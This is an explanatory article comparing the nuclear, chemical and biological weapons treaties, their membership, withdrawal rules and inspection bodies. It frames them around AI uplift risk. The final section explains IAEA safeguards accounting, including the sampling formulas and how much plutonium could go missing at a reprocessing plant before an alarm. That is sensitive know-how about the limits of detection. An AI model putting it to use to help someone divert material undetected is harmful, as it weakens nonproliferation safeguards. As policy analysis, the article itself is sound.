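# The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties compared, and what their strength means for AI risk and AI treaties

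## What do the three treaties ban, and who checks?

Three treaties form the core of international law against weapons of mass destruction. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons for all its parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear sites and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical ones, but no equivalent body inspects for biological weapons.

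Because of that difference, nuclear controls are seen as strong and biological controls as weak. Several companies that build advanced AI systems treat the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon as a more serious risk than the help it might give to someone making a nuclear one, and defenders of this ranking point in part to the controls on nuclear material. Whether the treaties support that argument, and what their record implies for governments that want a treaty on AI, depends on details that these reputations leave out, starting with what each treaty forbids.

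### The nuclear bargain

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty divides them into two classes with unequal obligations. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. Every other party promises never to make or acquire a nuclear explosive. Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, but the treaty sets no deadline for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

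In return, the parties keep a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The NPT does not ban enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, although either activity can bring a state close to having the material for a bomb. Arguments about a suspected programme are therefore often about its purpose. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegate accused Iran of enriching uranium to "levels with no civilian purpose". Iran's delegate replied that the country "obviously had no nuclear activity" when the United States and Israel attacked it.

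The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the NPT. Its statute let it apply safeguards to its own projects, and to any state's activities if that state asked. Safeguards are the records, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. The NPT made them compulsory for parties without nuclear weapons. Each of these parties must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and that agreement, more than the NPT itself, gives inspectors the right to enter a plant. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all have offered some facilities for inspection.

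### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

Chemical and biological weapons have a longer legal history. After the gas warfare of the First World War, states signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". It entered into force in 1928 and still binds its parties. But it bans only use, so a state could still research, manufacture and stockpile these weapons without limit. Many states joined with a reservation that let them answer a gas attack in kind, and for them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the weapons first. It set up no body to check compliance.

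Negotiators returned to the problem in the late 1960s and, at Britain's suggestion, treated biological and chemical weapons separately. Biological weapons looked easier to give up, because armies doubted their usefulness and the United States renounced its own in 1969. But the large powers held big stocks of chemical weapons, and Western governments would not give theirs up without inspections. The BWC therefore came first, opening for signature in 1972 and entering into force in 1975. It committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those negotiations took about twenty more years.

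Under Article I of the BWC, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, and the treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may hold anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it would break the rule if it grew far more than the vaccine work could explain. Parties must also destroy any biological weapons they have and must not help others obtain them. Article I does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but the parties have since declared at their review conferences that use would violate the BWC.

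The CWC opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025). Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and those that had them had to destroy them under inspection. The OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles in July 2023. Under the treaty's general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

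Whether the CWC allows the use of a chemical can depend on the purpose. Police may fire CS tear gas at a riot, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare violates the treaty. In three reports since November 2024, the OPCW has confirmed CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine collected near the front line. Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying the chemical, so those missions did not try to establish who had used it. The OPCW could not have tracked the gas beforehand either, because the CWC requires parties to declare the riot control agents they hold but not to accept routine inspections of them.

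### Verification, compliance, dual-use, uplift

Compliance means that a state keeps its treaty obligations, and verification means that an outside body checks whether it does. A state can comply without verification, as most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) presumably do, and an inspected state can still cheat.

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and the OPCW verified that the declared weapons were destroyed. For years afterwards, the OPCW reported that the declaration was incomplete, and it found that the Syrian armed forces had carried out several chemical attacks. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors visited 19 sites during 2025 and gathered enough information to conclude that Syria had failed to declare at least two further locations. The verification of destruction was sound, but it covered only what Syria had declared, and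 confirming undeclared locations took many more years and a change of government.

Dual-use goods have both peaceful and weapons uses. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or bombs, chlorine can purify drinking water or serve as a poison gas, and fermenters can make vaccines or grow pathogens for weapons. All three treaties cover dual-use goods, so none of them simply bans a list of substances.

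Uplift is how much an AI system increases someone's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a public textbook adds very little, whereas a system that could spot why an amateur's experiment keeps failing might add a lot. The programme for a BWC meeting in August 2026, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026), includes a briefing for states by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The briefing's organiser, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, wrote in the event description that frontier AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to the misuse of biology. The description gives no data, but it states the usual worry.

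Uplift matters most for individuals and small groups, who start with little expertise, but the treaties bind states. The treaties reach private people only through the criminal laws and licensing rules that each state passes. The OPCW counts 131 of the 193 CWC parties as having comprehensive legislation of this kind, which leaves 62 with partial measures or none.

### The checking bodies side by side

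The IAEA does much besides inspection, including cancer care and reactor safety, so its total size overstates its size as a watchdog. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39% of the operating budget. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists about 2,500 employees, but that figure covers the whole agency, and a count of the inspectorate alone would be more useful. The field figures for 2025 come from a video the IAEA showed at a November conference, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

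The BWC has an Implementation Support Unit, a small office inside UNODA that organises meetings and collects paperwork but has no power to inspect. Under the arrangement UNODA records for 2023 to 2026, the treaty's parties set the unit's budget and consider its annual report at a three-day meeting each December. The figures for the OPCW's staff and budget, and for the BWC's parties, staff and cost, are rounded.

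| | NPT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Parties | 191 | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Core obligation | Five states must pursue disarmament; all others must never acquire nuclear weapons | No party may make, hold or use chemical weapons | No party may make or hold biological or toxin weapons |
| Checking body | IAEA | OPCW | None; a support unit runs the meetings |
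| Staff | About 2,500 in the whole agency, per CNN | About 500 | About four |
| Annual budget | €442.1 million in 2026, with €171.4 million for verification, per the IAEA | Around €80 million | A few million dollars at most, meetings included |
| Inspections a year | Nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 2025, per Xinhua | 200 industry inspections planned for 2025 and 210 for 2026, per the OPCW | None |
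| Formal route for complaints | The IAEA's board reports a state to the UN Security Council | A party asks for clarification, or for an inspection at short notice, through the OPCW's Executive Council | A party consults the others or complains to the Security Council |

The inspection counts do not measure the same thing. An OPCW industry inspection is a visit to a chemical plant, whereas the IAEA's "in-field verifications" cover several kinds of work at nuclear sites. The IAEA also relies on instruments left on site. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The table still shows a difference in scale. The IAEA spends roughly twice as much on verification alone as the OPCW spends on everything, and the BWC's support unit has only a few staff.

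Both inspectorates are short of money. The IAEA's member states froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, cutting €51 million from the proposal, while the agency was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. The OPCW emptied its reserve fund in October 2025 because many states, including major contributors, had paid their dues late. That fund covers at most about five weeks of work.

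### What "strong" should mean

Staff and money measure the effort put into a treaty, but a treaty could have plenty of both and still fail. Comparing the strength of regimes therefore requires better tests. A regime here means a treaty together with the agencies, export controls and Security Council powers that support it. Five tests seem sufficient: coverage, detection, enforcement, adaptation and effect on behaviour.

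A treaty's coverage depends on which states have joined and how much of their activity can be checked. The three treaties look almost identical in membership, with only four states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. They differ greatly in how much can be checked, since parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have accepted a broad ban but no inspections.

Detection is the chance that cheating would come to light in time for anyone to act. Where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider information and access, the agency may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, with no sign of hidden activities. The EEAS's *EU statement* to the IAEA's board in June 2026 lists 75 states with that conclusion and 63 with the protocol in force whose evaluation was still going on. The agency has not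 yet ruled out undeclared work in those 63, so the assurance is more modest than talk of "strong controls" suggests, though still far greater than anyone can offer about a biological laboratory.

Nuclear violations can be referred to the UN Security Council, as happened when the IAEA reported Iran in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Under the chemical treaty, governments have to raise suspected violations themselves. Benin, Chad and Mauritania had to request answers about alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan because the OPCW's secretariat has "no authority to seize itself of any matter".

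Adaptation means whether rules and checks keep pace with science. A general-purpose criterion helps the rules keep pace because it covers poisons and microbes that nobody has invented yet. Checks and institutions adapt more slowly. The OPCW's draft budget for 2026–2027 proposed one new post for AI and data science, combined with knowledge management. The BWC working group on strengthening the treaty ended its second-to-last session, in August 2026, with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

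The most important test of a treaty is whether it changes behaviour, but this is also the hardest to apply, because states might have refrained anyway. CBW Events (2026), a newsletter that follows the BWC meetings, concedes that the treaty lacks an institution and formal verification, but argues that it has had "an underlying success", because biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. That is a fair argument against equating strength with inspectors, but it is weaker evidence for the BWC, since armies may have rejected these weapons because they are unreliable on a battlefield and can infect one's own side. It is also unclear how much the nuclear treaty contributed, since plutonium and enriched uranium are expensive and difficult to make whether or not an inspector is watching. If the main obstacle to a bomb is physical, better advice from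 an AI may leave most of that obstacle in place, and the inspectors deserve only part of the credit for a low risk rating.

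## Who is bound, who stays outside and how can a state leave?

Inspectors can enter a country only after its government has accepted a treaty that lets them in, and the government can later withdraw from it. The BWC and the CWC each require all parties to give up the same weapons, while under the NPT most parties give up nuclear weapons and five others keep them.

### Two classes under the NPT

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, sets 1 January 1967 as the cutoff between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. When negotiators settled on that date, the most recent country to test its first bomb was China, in October 1964. A state that built a bomb after the cutoff can join only by giving it up. South Africa did this, dismantling six weapons before it joined in 1991. India, which first tested in 1974, has always refused.

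The negotiators made the division between the two classes of state very hard to change. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. Non-nuclear states had some leverage at first, because the treaty ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide how long to extend it. They lost that leverage in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

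Non-nuclear states get two promises in return. Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" and commits all parties to exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible. The right covers only activity that conforms to the ban on weapons. Article IV doesn't mention uranium enrichment. Iran argues that the right includes it, while the United States has long denied that the article creates any specific right to enrich.

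In a single sentence, Article VI requires parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Nuclear-weapon states have tended to stress the last item, which makes their own disarmament look like one part of a distant, larger goal. The International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly in a non-binding 1996 advisory opinion, holding that states must both start negotiations on nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion.

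Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argues that none of the five can credibly claim to comply. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) points to the expiry of New START in February 2026. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and its expiry left the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The five can answer that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and it has more or less stopped.

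The parties to the NPT disagree about whether disarmament is one of its main purposes. Diplomats usually describe the treaty as having three "pillars" (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use). According to Surf Wiki's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, critics of that phrase think the treaty is mainly about non-proliferation and that the word "pillars" wrongly suggests all three have equal weight.

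The other two treaties avoid this quarrel by applying the same ban to every party. The BWC, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text*, gave parties nine months to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful use. The CWC gave states with chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, and also required them to destroy or convert the factories. Russia and the United States both missed the deadline, though neither was exempt. Some inequality remains in enforcement. A BWC party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto any action.

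### Does the inequality undermine the NPT?

Critics of the two classes argue that a rule looks illegitimate when its strongest backers exempt themselves from it. Brazil may ask why nuclear weapons are too dangerous for it but not for France, and why France's security justifies having them when its own does not. A state that feels cheated has less reason to accept tougher inspections or to punish a violator, and the five nuclear-weapon states add to the grievance by continuing to modernise their arsenals.

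Some of the frustrated states wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans every party from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It is the nuclear counterpart of the chemical and biological bans. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. It entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. But all nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, and so have the allies that rely on American nuclear protection. The BWC and the CWC could bind the major powers equally because those powers were ready to give up the weapons. The nuclear powers were not ready to do so when the NPT was signed in 1968, and they would probably have stayed out of an equal treaty.

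Defenders of the NPT reply that having neighbours without nuclear weapons is more useful to a non-nuclear state than fairness. Its own promise not to acquire them makes it easier for its neighbours to promise the same, and the IAEA checks them all. On this view, the bargain is worth keeping whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states ever disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) criticises the five severely, but calls the treaty's record on proliferation impressive by historical standards and notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared.

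The NPT may reduce the number of nuclear-armed neighbours a state has to worry about, but it does not protect the state from those that remain. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil and joined the NPT in 1994, with assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it anyway. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and Israel attacked safeguarded nuclear sites in Iran, which had unresolved breaches of its own.

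### Three failed conferences

The parties to the NPT review it roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last agreed on a substantive one in 2010. Non-nuclear states angry about the treaty's inequality were mostly not the ones that blocked agreement at the next three conferences, which suggests that inequality isn't what is breaking the treaty.

In 2015 and again in 2022, a nuclear-weapon state put a regional interest ahead of agreement on the final document of the NPT review conference. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a project aimed largely at Israel. The UN General Assembly later arranged such a conference without American support, and it first met in November 2019, according to an OPCW background paper prepared for it. In 2022 Russia objected to language on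 Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops were occupying.

The 2026 conference, in New York, was messier. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early to leave time for bargaining. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the text shrank from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the last, and describes the five nuclear-weapon states working together, despite their other quarrels, to remove specific commitments on disarmament. By the United Nations' account, the cuts included references to a successor to New START, a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and a halt in producing fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion). A statement that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons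 was also removed. The last draft still called for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The non-nuclear majority won one dispute, keeping language in support of the treaty banning nuclear tests despite American objections.

Viet issued a near-final text at midnight before the last day. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an eyewitness account by a scholar who follows the treaty, reports that only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. It expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on the reference to Iran. Iran refused it, and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

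The sentence resembles Article II, which already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons, but Article II binds a state only while it remains a party, and "never" has no such limit. Read literally, the paragraph would have committed Iran alone to a promise that outlasts the treaty.

Viet did not put the text to the conference, and said that no single state had blocked it. To save the least controversial part, the United States proposed moving seven paragraphs on improving the review process into a separate decision, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected, and China argued that delegates could not pick one piece out of a package. Chatham House counts Iran among the blockers too. The paragraphs were modest. According to Elbahtimy, the nuclear-weapon states would have discussed their national reports only in the next review cycle, in a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded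 civil society.

The inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states therefore explains why the text was weak better than it explains why the text was not adopted. If the United States and Iran had agreed on wording, the other delegations might well have accepted a document that gave them very little on disarmament. Six of the more demanding states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained afterwards that non-nuclear states had shown flexibility and nuclear-weapon states had not. None of the six left the treaty, which suggests that they value it for something besides disarmament.

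How much a failed conference matters is disputed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that every legal obligation remains in force, and IAEA inspections do not depend on a final document. Elbahtimy calls this kind of reassurance misguided, because a treaty's strength depends on continued political acceptance as well as on its text. The damage is more likely to be slow, as a state that came away with nothing in 2015, 2022 and 2026 will be harder to persuade to accept stricter inspections or vote against a violator. The next review conference is in 2031.

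### The holdouts

Only a dozen states are holdouts, meaning they are outside at least one of the three treaties. That count includes North Korea, whose status under the NPT is disputed.

| State | NPT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Outside | Signed, not ratified | Outside |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal; status disputed | Outside | Party |
| Egypt | Party | Outside | Signed, not ratified |
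| South Sudan | Outside | Outside | Party |
| India, Pakistan | Outside | Party | Party |
| Syria, Haiti, Somalia | Party | Party | Signed, not ratified |
| Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea | Party | Party | Outside |

India objects to the NPT's unequal terms, which it calls discriminatory, and could now join only by giving up its nuclear weapons. It has since obtained an exemption that lets it buy nuclear fuel and equipment abroad. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and holds that regional peace must come before regional disarmament.

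Egypt belongs to the NPT and resents that Israel does not. It has linked joining the CWC to Israel's joining the NPT, so Israel's absence from the nuclear treaty helps keep Egypt out of the chemical one. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, said that Egypt, Israel and North Korea all had "regional reasons" for staying out. *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV on 1 December 2026, carried an appeal by Iran's UN mission for the world to force Israel into all the treaties.

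A state outside a treaty can still have contact with its members. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) records that Israel registered six observers at the 2024 conference of the CWC's parties and that its ambassador spoke there. North Korea did not formally respond to any of the OPCW's approaches.

Some of the others probably remain outside for administrative reasons. South Sudan, independent since 2011, announced in December 2017 that it had almost finished the process of joining the CWC, but it is still not a party. Money can't be the obstacle to joining the BWC. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) estimates that the eight missing states would together owe less than $18,000, including $21 each for Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia, $64 for Chad and $11,922 for Israel, the largest amount. Small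 states are still joining, and CBW Events (2025) reports that Comoros and Kiribati became the BWC's 188th and 189th parties in 2025.

### How a state leaves

The three treaties have nearly identical withdrawal clauses. A party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events in a notice to the other parties and the Security Council, three months ahead under the NPT and the BWC and 90 days ahead under the CWC. The CWC also requires notice to its own Executive Council and to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, leaving the CWC does not release a state from the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons.

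The withdrawing state decides for itself whether its reasons justify leaving. Neither the other parties nor the Security Council can refuse the notice, though the Council can act under its general powers if it finds a threat to peace. The three-month notice period gives the Council time to try persuasion or pressure.

Withdrawal is more dangerous under the NPT than under the other two treaties because Article IV lets a state build enrichment plants and accumulate enriched uranium under IAEA seal before it gives notice. Its safeguards agreement normally lapses when its membership ends, and by then it already has the material. In 2009 the Security Council urged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear goods from a state that leaves, and affirmed that such a state remains responsible for earlier violations. Article X, the NPT's withdrawal clause, hasn't changed. The TPNW has a stricter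 rule, which requires twelve months' notice and doesn't let a state leave while it is fighting a war.

States have rarely used these withdrawal clauses. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving one of the three treaties. Arms Control Law's *Palestine* (2018) describes a near case, in which Palestine applied to join the CWC, cancelled its application in January 2018 before membership took effect, and joined that May.

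### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. Article III gave it about eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their measurements did not match the plutonium North Korea had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, blaming American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's alleged bias. The United States, Russia and Britain, which hold the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether these amounted to extraordinary events. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider.

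On 11 June 1993, a day before its notice of withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" the withdrawal after talks with the United States. Under an agreement of October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. It was still unclear how much plutonium North Korea had already made. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to find out, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), but North Korea refused to discuss a programme of work.

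The agreement collapsed in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied having admitted it. The fuel deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had used up all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

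Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and restarting it later. Many governments therefore held that North Korea had to give a new three months' notice, which would have ended on 10 April 2003. Others doubted that a state already in breach could leave to escape the consequences. The parties have never ruled on either point. At later meetings the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate, so nobody had to decide whether to put it on a table. The usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

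The Security Council took no action during the warning period. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, and the Council met on 9 April, a day before the longer notice would have run out. In a joint statement with five other governments in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT, but it tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

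Five days later the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to comply with the NPT's obligations, so its disputed legal status mattered much less. The Council also banned trade in major weapons and in nuclear and missile goods. North Korea tested again in 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in September 2017, and the sanctions grew until they covered most of its exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its oil imports. The sanctions then stopped growing. China and Russia vetoed new ones in 2022, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that had monitored the existing ones. At the 2026 review conference the drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

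North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was slow and brought sanctions that have made the country poorer, but it worked. The sanctions have not disarmed North Korea, and its leaders now have a nuclear arsenal and a permanent member of the Security Council willing to protect them. It is less clear whether other governments would copy North Korea. Few could bear that degree of isolation, and none has tried to leave in more than twenty years.

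### What near-universal membership shows

A party to a treaty cannot claim that the rule doesn't apply to it, and it gains rights against the other parties. In November 2026, Israel's defence minister accused Iran of developing chemical weapons but declined to say where the work was going on, Arab News reported in *Katz accuses Iran of developing chemical weapons, seeking to revive nuclear program*. Iran is a party to the CWC, so another party could ask the OPCW to search a suspected site at short notice, but Israel can't because it never ratified the convention.

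Membership totals, however, are poor evidence of how well a treaty limits weapons. Most members never wanted a nuclear bomb or a nerve agent, so they give up almost nothing by joining. The few states with the motive and the means to build such weapons matter most for a ban, and they are overrepresented among the absentees. The commonly cited total for the NPT is 191 parties, but four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside it, if North Korea is counted as having left. India and Pakistan alone are home to about a fifth of the world's people.

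States that join a treaty can still break it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the BWC and ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after ratifying it. Syria's government used chemical weapons while it was a party to the CWC. Islamic State militants also used them in the same war (CBW Magazine, 2025), but as a non-state group they could not join the treaty.

The OPCW says that only universal membership can assure the world that every chemical arsenal has been declared and destroyed. Universal membership is necessary for that but not sufficient, because Syria joined and still submitted an incomplete declaration.

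## How do inspectors account for nuclear material, and what can they miss?

The NPT would mean little if nobody could check what its members were doing. The IAEA can check, up to a point, because every nuclear weapon needs material that is rare, measurable and very hard to make.

### A weapon with a countable ingredient

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, and the IAEA counts uranium as directly usable in weapons only from 20%. Raising the percentage takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it as they run, but a reprocessing plant must separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

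A power reactor alone therefore does not give its owner the material for a bomb. An older study excerpted in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium* describes a "gap still to be closed" for countries with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. It warns that safeguards will be much less reassuring if stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium spread. How scarce these materials remain depends partly on what governments choose to build and sell.

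Inspectors can keep accounts of fissile material because it is scarce, gives off radiation that instruments can identify, and does not multiply. If someone takes a kilogram from a store, the store is a kilogram short. This kind of accounting is useless for germs, because a microbiologist can regrow a culture from a trace.

The IAEA's unit of account is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is a planning figure, not the smallest amount that would work, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less.

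| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | One to three weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | As above | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural and low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

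The quantities and manufacturing times come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The times assume a state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. The one-month goal for detecting a loss, which *Unsafeguardable* cites in its critique of safeguards at fuel plants, is longer than the one to three weeks in the same row. A state that had prepared thoroughly could therefore finish the components before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Few states could prepare that thoroughly without leaving other traces, and the IAEA now tailors its inspection plans to each country, but the goal still offers less warning than it seems to.

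### From declaration to conclusion

Inspections follow a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1971, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use. The state first declares its nuclear material in a report due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also submits the design of each facility. States could once wait to do this until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design as soon as a government decides to build. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so it doesn't cover mines and ore mills.

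The operator of each plant then keeps books for one or more "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state reports changes to the IAEA monthly. From time to time, typically once a year, the operator takes stock, and inspectors compare the stock with the books. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

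At most reactors the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants handle gas, liquid or powder. Some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and no instrument measures the rest perfectly, so the MUF is almost never zero. It can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material.

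Between visits, seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether their earlier findings still hold. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them, and battery-powered seals also log the time. Unattended radiation detectors can track fuel as it moves. If the IAEA loses this unbroken record, which it calls "continuity of knowledge", it has to measure the material again. The agency told its board that it has been unable to do this for 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025 (IAEA, 2026).

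Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. Their routine access covers only "strategic points" agreed beforehand. The agreement also caps routine inspections at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. At a large plutonium plant, the annual cap is 30 times the square root of the yearly throughput in kilograms, so a plant handling 8 tonnes could receive almost 2,700 person-days. The IAEA's budget is more likely than this cap to limit inspections.

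They do not measure every container. Suppose that a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. If a significant quantity were missing, at least four cans would be empty or filled with something else. The IAEA works out how many to check with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number that would have to be defective, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. For a 90% chance of picking at least one defective can, inspectors must check 88 of the 200. If they accept a 50% chance, 32 will do.

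After each inspection, the IAEA sends the state its findings, usually within 60 days, and asks about anything that does not match. Analysts then combine the results with trade records, satellite images and information from other governments. The agency reports its conclusions about countries once a year. For 2024, it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, after work at more than 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025). It claims to offer credible but not absolute assurance.

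### Why a plutonium plant's books never balance

Japan designed its long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's reference figure for the error in closing the balance at such a plant is a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results scatter) of 1%. For 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The error limits what inspectors can detect, because they cannot raise an alarm every time the books fail to balance. The IAEA generally accepts about a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the MUF has to exceed 2.33 standard deviations, or about 186 kg, to trigger an alarm. If 8 kg were really missing, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 1% to 1.3%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities, would have to be missing.

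Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew attention to this problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls Miller's paper "seminal" and argues that the IAEA should prioritize better accounting at declared plants over streamlining its inspections. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reached much the same conclusion as Miller. The project, based at the University of Texas, wanted governments to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

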